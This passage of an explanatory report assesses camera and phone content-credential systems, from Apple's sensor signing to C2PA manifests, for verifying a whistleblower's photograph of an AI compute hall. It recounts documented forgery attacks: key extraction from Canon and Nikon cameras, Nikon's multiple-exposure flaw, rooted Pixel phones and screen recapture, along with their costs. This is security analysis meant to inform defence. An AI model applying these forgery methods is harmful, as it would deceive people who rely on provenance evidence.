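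Suppose the phone collects a token at 2.02 pm, the employee takes the photograph at 2.10, and the second token arrives at 2.11. The official learns that the employee took it between 2.02 and 2.11. If the building blocks phone signals, the last token before the photograph might date from 8.50 am and the next one from 6.30 pm. The window grows to almost ten hours, but is still narrow enough to refute a company's claim that it emptied the hall in March.

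If the first token fails its check, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest possible date because the feature did not exist before then. For a photograph from December, the window would then cover more than eight months.

Apple's method is more reliable than the Pixel's clock on a compromised phone. Malicious software could give the sensor an old token or delay the request for the second one, but either would only widen the window, which would still contain the true time. The Pixel, however, gives a single time rather than a range, which helps if the employee has been offline all day and the exact hour matters.

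### From negative to reference image

The digital negative can stay on the phone indefinitely, or the employee could give it to the official undeveloped. To develop it, somebody uploads it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data they process.

The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave come from the same phone. A neural network then scores how closely the raw data resembles the output of a real Apple sensor. The servers carry out the demosaicing, brightness adjustment and compression only after these checks, and Apple's signing service then signs the result. The final signature combines two methods, one of which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

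The employee gets an editable ordinary photograph and a reference image that shows what the sensor recorded. If the employee edits a colleague's face out of the photograph, the face remains in the reference image. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later, so an employee who wants to keep the original evidence has to restore it before then.

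Even with sensor signing, people must trust software, because Apple's servers produce the picture they see. Outsiders can examine that software, except for the neural network. Apple says experts can verify that development does not alter the negative, and it keeps a tamper-evident public log of every software version it runs. Gregory reports that Apple keeps the neural network's workings private and considers this defensible, because publishing them would help forgers.

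If a fake gets through, Apple can revoke one photograph or every photograph from a particular sensor. It might do the latter if a series of pictures from one phone drifts too far from what its sensors should physically produce. This is more precise than withdrawing a certificate from a whole camera model, but Apple could still revoke a genuine photograph of the server hall because of other pictures taken with the same phone.

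The whole system depends on Apple, which certifies the sensors, runs the time service and the servers, makes the final signature and decides what to revoke. An official who doubts Apple's judgement has no other authority to ask. Most of the security claims also come from Apple, and at the start of December 2026 the phones had been on sale for less than three months.

Availability is also narrow. Only the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max can take reference images (Apple, 2026). The feature was not available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the EU, users could not take reference images at launch but could develop and view them, so an official in Brussels could check a photograph that an employee had taken in California. Viewing one requires an Apple device running a 2026 version of its operating system, and apps on such a device can also display them using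 Apple's tools.

### A proposal to secure the link instead

A phone could also protect the pixels on their way to the processor and sign the finished picture there. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes such a design for photographs and video.

Jang starts with MIPI CSI-2, the standard internal connection that most cameras and phones use to carry pixel data from the sensor. In its usual form, it neither encrypts the data nor proves where it came from. Adapters that convert an ordinary video signal into this format are openly on sale, so somebody could connect one in place of the sensor and play an AI-made video into a genuine phone. The phone would treat the video as its own camera's output, and a signing app would produce a valid credential for it.

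In the proposed design, the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other, so that the processor can reject an adapter. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a short authentication code, which the processor checks to make sure nobody changed the frame on the way. The frames also carry sequence numbers, which prevent an attacker from replaying genuine frames recorded earlier.

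The processor decrypts the frames inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the chip that the main operating system cannot read or modify. It also produces the finished picture and signs a C2PA manifest there, so the unsigned picture never enters the part of the phone where ordinary apps run.

Jang's design avoids two drawbacks of Apple's. The phone can finish a signed picture without uploading anything, and the result works with any C2PA validator. But the sensor's authentication code proves the data's origin only to the processor. The recipient gets no signature from the sensor and has to trust that the protected software worked correctly. In Apple's design, servers check the sensor's own signature after the data has left the phone.

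The prototype covered only a small part of the design. Jang connected a Sony sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, through a programmable chip that computed the authentication codes. One frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles. Video at 30 frames a second would therefore need

10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second,

or a clock speed of at least 300 MHz, which was more than Jang's circuit could manage on that chip. Jang concluded that the design needs dedicated cryptographic hardware.

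The same figures suggest why photographs are easier than video. At that rate per pixel, a 48-megapixel photograph would take about 200 million cycles. Even a slow 100 MHz chip could do that in two seconds, which a photographer might tolerate, but a video camera has only a thirtieth of a second for each frame.

Many parts of Jang's design already exist. In 2024 the MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the link standard, published specifications for authenticating and encrypting camera data, mainly for cars. They protect the data only as far as the processor, so they do not help someone who later receives the file. Jang also points to an earlier system by Truepic that used the protected camera path in Qualcomm's phone chips to make signed photographs. Jang's full design, which is still a proposal, would extend such protection to an open format that any manufacturer could adopt.

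### Can a device that signs offline be trusted?

Young and colleagues, who are sceptical about signing on devices in general, conclude that high-confidence results "aren't feasible when provenance is added by a conventional offline device", such as a camera or sound recorder without a connection. If that held for every device that signs on its own, the official could never have much confidence in the employee's photograph.

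They compare a device with a data centre. The people who run a signing service in a data centre want it to work properly, and outsiders cannot easily interfere. The owner of a personal computer can modify any program on it, and little stops the wrong program from using the key. Even a well-protected program can receive false input, so a valid signature from such a machine does not show that the manifest was true.

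These reasons all concern whether somebody other than the owner can check what the device was running and where the pixels came from. They have little to do with being offline. A laptop with a good internet connection has the same problems, because its owner still controls the software.

Young and colleagues make an exception for phones, where they call the problem "relatively tractable" and cite the Pixel 10. Android and Apple's iOS can both detect whether someone has removed the system's built-in restrictions, and both can protect an app from the phone's owner as well as from other apps. The Pixel's attestation guards against replaced software and use of the key by the wrong app, but not fully against false input, because the path from the sensor remains unprotected.

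The iPhone 18 Pro, released eight months after their report, goes further. Its sensor signs the input, and a data centre produces the final signature. The employee can take the photograph offline, but needs a connection before anybody can see a reference image. This design fits their advice to build protected signing into the hardware, and uses the kind of secure online environment they trust most.

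Their conclusion applies most clearly to ordinary camera bodies. Replacing a camera's firmware is harder than replacing a program on a laptop, so a camera is probably somewhat safer than the personal computer in their example. But the official still has to trust the manufacturer's account of what the firmware did. A Leica and a Pixel both produce a valid signature offline, but the Pixel's comes with much better evidence about how it was made.

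Young and colleagues argue for keeping offline signing, because secure capture should be widely available in places with poor internet access and many high-risk situations rule out online services altogether. They recommend that certificates reflect how secure the signing environment was, and that validators warn users when that environment was weakly secured.

California's AI Transparency Act may make signing more common. Manufacturers of devices that record photographs, video or sound must offer users the option of adding provenance data, for devices produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. Young and colleagues warn that poorly drafted requirements of this kind could flood people with insecure metadata that anyone can edit.

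### Sound recordings

Suppose that instead of photographing the hall, the employee makes an audio recording of a meeting in which a manager admits that nobody has declared it. None of the devices described here would sign that recording. The C2PA standard supports audio files, but a device that signs them as it records is missing.

A hash of a whole video file normally covers the soundtrack, so if the video is signed, the official could detect whether somebody replaced the manager's words after signing. But the signature does not show that the sound came from the camera's own microphone. Apple's and Jang's designs protect the image sensor, and neither includes a microphone that signs or authenticates the sound it records.

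An Android app could in principle record sound and sign it with an attested key, as the Pixel's camera app does for photographs. The official would then have evidence about the phone and the app, but the sound would be unprotected on its way from the microphone to the app. This gap matters because fake sound is hard for software to detect. Young and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the wide variety of languages, accents, voices and recording qualities a detector must handle.

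The table compares the designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Device | What it signs | Where it signs | Evidence of time | Network need | Stills, video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica M11-P | Finished file | Camera body | Camera's clock | None to take a signed picture | Stills |
| Sony Alpha and FX, individual licence | Finished JPEG or raw file | Camera body | Capture time recorded by the camera | To buy the licence and issue reports | Stills; no video or separate sound |
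| Sony PXW-Z300, news organisations | Finished video file | Camera body | Capture time recorded by the camera | To use Sony's checking service | Video; no separate sound |
| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, news organisations | Finished file | Camera body | Camera's clock; Canon's service adds trusted timestamps | For certificates and timestamps | Stills; no separate sound |
| Nikon Z6III (suspended) | Finished file | Camera body | Camera's clock | To obtain the certificate | Stills; no separate sound |
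| Google Pixel 10 | Finished JPEG | Secure chip, at the request of an attested app | Signed time from a protected clock in the phone | For certificates and to set the clock; none at capture | Stills; video unconfirmed; no separate sound |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Photographs edited with AI | Editing software | Does not date the capture | Unclear | No unedited stills, video or sound |
| iPhone 18 Pro | Raw pixels, then the developed picture | Sensor, then Apple's servers | Earliest and latest possible time, from Apple's time service | None at capture; needed for the second token and for development | Stills; no video or sound |
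| *Signing Right Away* (proposal) | Finished file, made from authenticated pixels | Protected area of the main processor | Protected clock in the phone | None at capture | Stills and video; no sound |

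## Can a genuine device be made to sign a fake?

Since 2010, researchers have repeatedly forged the signatures of genuine cameras and phones or got the devices to sign fakes. So even if the photograph of the server hall passes every check, the company could reply that the employee got a real camera to sign a fake. The company could also try this itself, for example by publishing a signed photograph in which the room is empty.

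Each of them found a false assumption that the system depended on, and none had to break the mathematics behind the signature. Canon's system and Nikon's earlier one relied on nobody getting the key out of a camera. Nikon's later system relied on the camera signing only what it had just photographed. Google's relies on the phone staying under the control of the software it started with. Every system also relies on a real scene being in front of the lens, and a forger can get around that without breaking into the device.

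### Keys that came out of the camera

Canon and Nikon sold signing systems long before C2PA existed, mainly to police forces, insurers and news agencies. ElcomSoft, a Russian company that makes password-recovery and forensic software, broke both.

ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) announced that the company had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures, which Canon's verification kit accepted as originals. One fake showed an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon. The Associated Press was using Canon's system at the time to enforce its rules against photo manipulation.

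Canon's cameras used a method called HMAC, which computes a hash that mixes in a secret number, instead of a key pair. With the toy hash from earlier, suppose the secret is 5 and the camera puts it in front of the four pixels. For 52, 120, 200 and 33, the running total goes 5, 207, 537, 847, 290, so the code is 290. If somebody changes the first pixel to 53, the correct code becomes 81. Only a forger who knows the secret can work out that code and attach it to the altered picture, which will then pass the check. Whoever checks the picture needs the same secret, which is presumably why Canon's kit came with a smart card.

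The camera stored the secret in its working memory in readable form. Computerworld reported that Dmitry Sklyarov, the ElcomSoft analyst who found the flaw, also discovered that all cameras of the same model shared one secret in the second version of the system. Anyone who extracted it from one camera could forge pictures from every other camera of that model. Sklyarov extracted secrets from ten models and also broke the third version of the system. ElcomSoft said that Canon could not fix the existing cameras. For future ones, Sklyarov recommended keeping the secret in a separate chip that never exposes it and preventing the cameras from running other people's code.

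IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, did not catch the problem when it certified Canon's system in August 2007 under Common Criteria, at the second-lowest of seven levels. It revoked the certification in July 2011, after ElcomSoft's announcement.

Nikon's system seemed more secure, because it used a proper key pair and its checking software needed only the public key. But the cameras stored the private key insecurely. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) describes how ElcomSoft extracted the key from a camera and signed forged pictures that Nikon's software accepted. The flaw affected every Nikon model with the feature at the time, including the D3X, D700 and D300S. According to Katalov, who ran ElcomSoft, Nikon sent only a standard reply about contacting the dealer.

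These breaks also cast doubt on old photographs. If a small company could extract the key, somebody else might have done so years before and kept quiet, and nothing in a signed picture would reveal this. Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled co-writing a paper about fifteen years earlier that proposed limiting the damage from a stolen key with a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before. A thief can still add fakes at the end of the chain, but cannot insert one among older pictures if somebody else already holds a later hash.

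Devices with secure chips follow most of Sklyarov's advice, and the Pixel 10 and iPhone 18 Pro do not share one key across a whole model. A thief who extracted a key from one of these phones could not use it to sign as every other phone of that model.

### A Nikon that signed other people's pictures

Nikon's current system has an entirely new design, but it failed within days of its release. Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6III in a firmware update on 27 August 2025 and called the feature a beta. The photographer Adam Horshack then found a way around it using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which overlays two pictures to make one. The mode let the user choose a raw file already on the memory card as one of the two pictures, and the camera did not check where that file came from.

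Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had set up signing on only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Horshack used the non-signing camera to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then had the signing camera overlay that picture on a frame shot with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing to the picture. The camera signed the result as its own photograph, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking page accepted it.

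At that point, a real camera had still photographed the graphic. Over the following weeks, Horshack removed that step by packaging an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane so that the camera treated it as a raw photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* stresses that the signed picture was a direct digital copy of the AI image. An official could not have exposed it by looking for traces a photographed screen may leave, such as a faint pixel grid.

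The secure parts of the camera all worked as intended. Horshack called the multiple-exposure mode a "soft target", meaning an ordinary feature that nobody had thought of as part of the security system. In principle, a simple fix would be to refuse unsigned files in multiple exposures, as PetaPixel suggested, or to stop signing multiple exposures altogether. But a modern camera has many features that combine, retouch or convert pictures, and its maker has to find every one that lets outside data in.

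Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and soon suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) printed the notice, in which Nikon promised an update once it had corrected the problem. The suspension stopped customers from loading new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing fakes as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service. Nikon then told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. It also switched off its online signature checking for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

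Horshack's fakes still passed on other validation sites, because those validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. The fakes failed once Horshack forced a validator to run that check. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and that the rest was up to the people who write validators.

The exact date the revocation took effect is unclear. PetaPixel reported it in September, while Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November. The difference could decide a case, because a fake with a trusted timestamp from October would fail verification if the revocation took effect in September but pass if it took effect in November.

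The revocation also hurt honest users. Nikon told them by email that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". If the employee had photographed the server hall with a Z6III in the first week of September 2025, the photograph would have lost its credential, and the company would have had a well-documented reason to call it a fake.

Nikon has not restored the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted in August that the service was still disabled after a year. Nikon released another firmware update for the Z6III in October, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) does not mention content credentials.

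### A phone under the attacker's control

The Pixel's secure chip and attestation address the mistakes that Canon and Nikon made. Lynch and Hanna reported that the phone's camera app had reached assurance level 2, the highest that C2PA defines, and that in September 2025 mobile apps could reach that level only on Android.

The security researcher David Buchanan attacked Android for that reason. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published on 25 August, includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential that describes it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel's camera app. Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube labelled as "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

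Buchanan attacked the phone without extracting any keys. The attack starts by gaining *root*, the highest level of control over a phone's operating system. Somebody with root can impersonate any app on the phone, including the camera app, and pass the secure chip whatever data they like. The chip signs the data because the request appears to come from the camera app. Young and colleagues had warned about this misuse of a key.

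### Why attestation does not notice

Attestation detects only one of the two ways to get root on an Android phone. The official way is to unlock the *bootloader*, the program that starts the operating system, and install a modified system. The phone's attestation then shows that the bootloader is unlocked, and Google refuses to issue certificates.

The other way is to use an *exploit*, a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in the phone. The phone starts normally, with a locked bootloader and genuine software, and the attacker takes control afterwards. Attestation reports the state of the bootloader, whose software the phone started and which security update it has, and the attack changes none of these. In the earlier startup example, a phone that somebody takes over an hour after startup still has the value 859, because it started with genuine software. Google's servers will therefore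 keep issuing certificates to it.

The intended defence is to fix flaws quickly. Once a patch exists, Google can refuse to give a phone any more certificates until the patch is installed, which shuts out anyone who relies on the old flaw. Buchanan gives several reasons why this only partly works.

The patches do not always come in time. When Buchanan published the attack, anyone could download an exploit that gave root access on fully updated Pixel phones. Buchanan had tried it on two older models, the Pixel 8a and 9a. Buchanan attributes the growing number of such exploits partly to language models and thinks the exploits now appear faster than Google can ship fixes.

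Google also cannot patch a flaw that it doesn't know about. Governments and companies that break into phones for investigators collect exploits and keep them secret. In September 2026, Google confirmed that attackers had used a modem-related flaw against a "limited" number of Pixel phones (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Pixel phones were exploited in 'targeted' attack related to modem*). Nothing suggests that those attackers forged photographs, but somebody with such an exploit might be able to use it to do so.

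Finally, some attacks target the hardware. Buchanan's first forgeries came from a cheap method that physically disturbs the phone's memory, changing stored values so that the operating system's protections fail. Such attacks require having the phone in hand, so they are usually of little use against a stranger's phone. A forger, however, can buy a phone and work on it in private for as long as necessary.

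Buchanan's conclusion that C2PA on Android "is broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched" may be a little too strong. The same memory attack worked on a cheap Samsung phone until a security update switched on an extra layer of protection. Software can therefore block at least some hardware attacks, though Buchanan doubts this will be enough in practice. For now, the official cannot treat a valid Pixel credential as proof that a photograph came from the phone's sensor.

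### What Google and C2PA did about it

According to Buchanan, the relevant parties had known about the problems for at least 90 days. On the day of publication, Google apparently removed the camera label from the YouTube video, and Buchanan put up another one. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a reply or revoked the certificates involved.

Revocation would be awkward here because each Pixel certificate covers only one photograph. Revoking the certificate of a known fake would not stop the phone from signing another. To block the phone itself, Google would have to recognise it when it requests more certificates, even though it looks normal. Google could instead refuse certificates to any phone that lacks a particular update, but this would also stop honest owners who are slow to install it from signing their photographs, and it would not prevent hardware attacks.

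The official can still use the date of the photograph. If an outside time service stamped the employee's photograph months before the exploit became public, a forger would have needed a private exploit or a hardware attack. If the photograph dates from August 2026, anybody with a suitable Pixel and some technical confidence could have forged it. The company would surely point out that an employee of an AI developer is more likely than most people to have that confidence.

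### What signing in the sensor would have stopped

Buchanan's attack works because the secure chip signs data that comes from outside the chip. The iPhone 18 Pro's sensor signs only its own measurements, so an attacker with root access could not get it to sign an AI-made image. The same design would have stopped Horshack's overlay, because software that combines two pictures produces pixel values that no sensor has signed.

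Apple says that neither a takeover of the phone's software nor tampering with the sensor can undermine a reference image. The claim about software follows fairly directly from the design, but the claim about tampering is harder to judge from outside the company. A well-equipped laboratory might try to read the key out of a sensor, or feed false electrical signals into the part that comes before the signing circuit. Apple would then have to rely on its neural network to notice that the data does not look like real sensor output, and on its ability to revoke every picture from that sensor. Google has no equally simple way to withdraw a phone's forgeries.

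Buchanan, writing before Apple released the system, expected Apple's control over hardware and software to give it a significant advantage. If so, the easiest attack might be to photograph a screen.

### Photographing a fake

*Recapture* means pointing a real camera at a screen or print. The sensor's signature shows that light of a certain brightness reached each pixel. In the toy example, a forger needs a screen that makes the sensor measure 52, 120, 200 and 33. The sensor then correctly signs these values, and every later check succeeds. Stronger keys or an even earlier signature would not help, because the fake reaches the sensor as light, before there is anything to sign. Apple's neural network does not obviously help either, since the raw data did come from an Apple sensor.

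Signed audio has the same weakness. A forger could play an AI-made voice through a loudspeaker in a meeting room, and a recorder that signed its microphone's output would sign the fake.

To detect recapture, the camera has to measure something about the scene besides its appearance. Sony's cameras record depth during the shot, which the company says helps verify whether the subject was three-dimensional "rather than a flat image displayed on a screen".

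Cameras commonly measure depth by comparing the views through the left and right sides of the lens. Near objects shift more between the two views than distant ones. In a real server hall, the closest rack might be 2 metres away, the next 5 and the far wall 20, so the shifts differ across the picture. If the camera films an image of the hall on a screen half a metre away, the racks and the wall are all at that distance, so the shifts show a flat surface.

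Some genuine subjects are also flat. The employee might want to photograph a printed memo, a floor plan or a monitor that shows how many chips a training run is using. A depth check would correctly report a flat subject for both the real monitor and a forged copy on the forger's own screen, so it could not help the official tell them apart. The check may also fail on distant scenes, such as a building across a valley, where differences in depth are too small to measure.

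A forger can also keep trying. Suppose a depth check wrongly passed one screen in twenty. A single attempt would then have a 5% chance of success, but if the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 would succeed is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79,

or 79%. Sony's free plan comes with 30 bonus credits for reports in the first month, so that many attempts need not cost much beyond the camera and the licence. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a check that rejects one screen would probably reject it again from a slightly different angle. Sony might also notice somebody submitting the same scene thirty times. Still, an error rate that sounds low for a single photograph may be too high when the forger can throw away the failures and show the official only the success.

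The official can run a similar test without Sony's technology by asking for several signed photographs from different positions. If the employee steps one metre to the side, a rack 2 metres away shifts by about 27 degrees, while a wall 20 metres away shifts by about 3. A forger cannot reproduce these shifts with only one fake picture, but could do so with a three-dimensional computer model of a hall, by putting a new view on the screen for each photograph. That takes more work and leaves more chances for a mistake. No depth check will help if the forger builds a physical set or stages the scene in a real room.

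### What each forgery costs and who could manage it

The table lists the attacks roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| How to get a signed fake | What the forger needs | Rough cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a screen or print | A signing device without a depth check, and a good screen | The price of the equipment | A hoaxer |
| Take over a phone with a public exploit | A phone that the exploit still works on, and some technical confidence | The price of the phone | A capable hoaxer, until Google patches the flaw |
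| Disturb a phone's memory | Physical access to the phone, and skill in electronics | Low, according to Buchanan | A skilled hobbyist or a company |
| Misuse a camera function | A camera with an overlooked feature, and patience | A few thousand dollars | A skilled hobbyist or a company |
| Take over a phone with a private exploit | A research team, or a seller | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars | A well-funded company or an intelligence service |
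| Extract a key from a secure chip or signing sensor | A specialised laboratory | Unknown, probably high | An intelligence service, perhaps a large company |
| Get a manufacturer or certificate authority to cooperate | Legal power, pressure or an insider | Depends on the country | An intelligence service |

Signing stops casual forgers who work only with files. When a journalist at Android Authority tried to make an AI-edited image look as though it came straight from a Pixel 10's camera, all the basic attempts failed. Most people who post fakes online would probably give up there. A more determined hoaxer would photograph a screen, and might get a convincing result from a phone that has no depth check. Hoaxers might not need the skill to compromise a phone themselves, because one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for any number of strangers.

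Horshack's attack used two cameras, which would have cost about $5,400 at the Z6III price Nikon Rumors gave at the time ($2,697 each). The main obstacle was finding the flaw, which took expertise. Once somebody publishes a flaw like this, others can repeat the attack with much less expertise, but the manufacturer can also start to fix it.

A private exploit lasts longer because nobody is working on a fix. Prize money gives some idea of the price. Hackers earned $560,000 for attacks on the Pixel 10 at the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Ireland (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). That is the total for the contest, so a single exploit may cost less, though a secret one that works reliably may cost more. Either way, a large AI developer could afford one to forge a photograph that might spare it a serious penalty. It could also use its own models to look for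 flaws. But the developer would take a considerable risk, since the people who did the work could expose it.

An intelligence service may already have a suitable exploit that it collected for spying on phones. If so, forging a photograph would take very little extra effort. The service might do this to accuse a rival country's AI developer of hiding a computing hall, or to protect a developer in its own country. It may also be able to compel a company to help. If a certificate authority on C2PA's trust list certified a key that the service controlled, the service could sign fakes on its own computers without a camera, and a validator would grade them as Trusted.

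## Does the credential survive on its way to the person who checks it?

Even if the employee's photograph of the server hall is genuine and the camera signed it correctly, the official needs both the manifest and the exact file the camera signed to confirm this. Many websites and apps remove the manifest or alter the picture on the way, usually without telling anyone.

### Missing credentials and mismatched ones

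Social media platforms usually resize and recompress an uploaded picture, then save it as a new file. Software that doesn't support C2PA typically leaves the manifest out of the new file. Converting a photograph to another format can also remove the manifest. A screenshot never includes it, because the phone saves whatever is on the screen as a new picture.

Some sites deliberately remove metadata. Ordinary metadata can reveal where somebody took a photograph, so deleting it protects users who never think about it, but this also deletes the manifest. News publishers remove metadata too, and C2PA's developer guidance names the New York Times as an example. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a file strip the credential.

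A validator reports a lost manifest differently from an altered picture. Suppose a platform compresses the four-pixel photograph and the first pixel changes from 52 to 53, which changes the hash from 685 to 476. If the platform also drops the manifest, the validator finds no credential. If the platform copies the manifest into the new file, the validator compares the new hash, 476, with the signed hash, 685, and reports that they do not match.

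The second result looks more suspicious, but its cause may be just as innocent. The official also learns more from it, because the intact signature shows that a certain kind of camera signed some picture. If there is a signed thumbnail, the official can compare it with the picture that arrived. A thumbnail of the same racks suggests that a platform compressed the file, while one of a different scene, such as a beach, suggests that somebody moved the manifest from another photograph.

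The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, checks images on news websites for credentials. By July 2026 it had analysed 6,845 images and found credentials in 15 of them, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its file. IPTC says such mismatches typically arise when a delivery network re-encodes the image.

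No camera maker signed any of those 15 manifests. OpenAI signed six, and IPTC itself, Adobe and Canva signed the rest. The three that Adobe signed could still contain an older manifest from a camera. These counts do not measure how many credentials were lost, because most of the photographs probably never had one.

### What happened when people uploaded credentialed files

The published tests of platforms used AI-made files because they were meant to find out whether platforms label AI content. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it had a content credential naming OpenAI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, and none gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had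 to open.

One video is a small sample, but eight removals out of eight is a clear result. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test of labels in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own AI tool.

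In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The results depended on the tool that made the file, the platform, and the device used to upload it.

IPTC traced some of these differences to the metadata that each platform reads. Instagram seemed to look for an unsigned tag that marks AI content and to ignore C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn seemed to read the manifests and ignore the tag. Pinterest looked for both, but recognised OpenAI's manifests and not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the C2PA specification. So even if a credential reaches a platform intact, the platform may not read it.

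The most recent test also examined what was left in the files after upload. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms on 21 September 2026. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of their AI origin. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
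|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The two tests used different files, so the columns do not measure progress precisely. Instagram's large gain may partly reflect the choice of AI tools.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts and looked for the original signals. The platforms had stripped most of them, but not those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect. Google's signal is a watermark hidden in the picture itself, so removing the metadata does not affect it. Only TikTok consistently recorded its own AI labels in the downloaded files, including as C2PA data.

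### What the tests mean for a camera's credential

A platform can read a credential during upload, decide whether to show a label, and then delete the credential. Instagram's 14 labels out of 17 are therefore no evidence that a camera's credential would survive there. Whoever checks the employee's photograph needs the signed manifest, not an AI label, and the Washington Post and Rijsbosch and colleagues both found heavy losses of manifests.

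None of these tests used a photograph from a signing camera. But a camera's manifest has the same format as an AI tool's and is stored in the same place in a given type of file, so software that drops one will presumably drop the other. A platform could still treat them differently. YouTube already labels some videos as captured with a camera, as Buchanan's forgery showed. TikTok may also go further, since it joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA 2026).

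The tests covered public posts, whereas the employee would more likely send the photograph in a private message or by email. A messaging app that compresses photographs would break the hard binding, as a platform does, but many apps preserve it by delivering the file unchanged when the user attaches it as a document. The employee cannot tell by looking at the picture whether the app has compressed it.

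The employee can test the route beforehand by taking a harmless photograph with the same device, sending it the same way and asking the recipient to run it through a validator. Putting the original in a ZIP archive also helps protect the credential, because services that resize pictures rarely open archives to do it.

### How a lost manifest can be found again

C2PA's remedy for stripped metadata is the *soft binding*, which identifies a picture by its content rather than its exact bytes. One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that encodes an identification number. The other is a *fingerprint*, a short code that software computes from the picture's general appearance.

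A toy fingerprint could have one digit per pixel, 1 if the pixel is brighter than the picture's average and 0 if not. The four pixels 52, 120, 200 and 33 average 101.25, so the fingerprint is 0110. If compression changes the first pixel to 53, the average becomes 101.5 and the fingerprint is still 0110, even though the hash changes completely.

Recovery works roughly like this:

1. A camera or an editing program adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint, or does both. It records them in the manifest and signs it. The watermark has to come before the signature, because it changes the pixels.
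2. The program stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, called a *manifest repository*.
3. A platform strips the manifest from the picture.
4. The official finds the picture online. The official's software looks for watermarks and computes fingerprints using methods from a list that C2PA maintains.
5. The software sends the result to a repository. Alternatively, the official uploads the picture and the repository's operator extracts the watermark or fingerprint. No single repository covers everything, so the software may have to try several.
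6. The repository returns the matching manifests.
7. The software checks the signature, and the official compares the manifest's thumbnail with the picture.

Manifests can already be looked up for some pictures. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, for example, describes a service that does this for pictures with a watermark called TrustMark. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* recommends combining watermarks and fingerprints with the manifest, since each may work when another fails.

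A recovered manifest still has to pass the hash test. If the platform only removed the manifest, the picture's hash is still 685, and the official gets the same assurance as if the manifest had stayed attached. If the platform also compressed the picture, the hash is 476, and the official knows only that the picture resembles one that a camera signed.

Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, for files that a secure online service had signed. They rated 20 as high-confidence, all of which included a matching hash. They advise against showing the weaker results to the general public, but think investigators can use them. Since most platforms compress what they receive, a picture from social media will usually give a weaker result. The official can treat the picture as a lead and ask for the original file.

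### False matches and the copy on the server

Two unrelated pictures can have the same fingerprint. In the toy example, a photograph with pixels 20, 180, 150 and 60 also gets 0110. Real fingerprints are much longer, but they must tolerate small differences, so some false matches are unavoidable. An attacker can also adjust a picture to create a false match. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review anything found by fingerprint.

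A related problem is that a forger may be able to copy a watermark from a genuine photograph onto a fake. The repository would then return a real camera's manifest for the fake. C2PA suggests also storing a fingerprint of the original photograph in the manifest and comparing it with the fingerprint of the picture being checked. This would expose an AI-made picture of a different room, but it might miss a subtle edit to the same photograph, such as a changed company name on one rack, which can alter the meaning without altering the fingerprint.

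Recovery also depends on someone having stored the manifest in advance. C2PA recommends leaving soft bindings optional, and a camera without a connection can't send anything to a repository. If a copy is stored, the photographer has to rely on the repository's operator to keep it available and secure. C2PA also warns that if the employee removes the location from the public version, a lookup may lead to an earlier manifest that still contains it.

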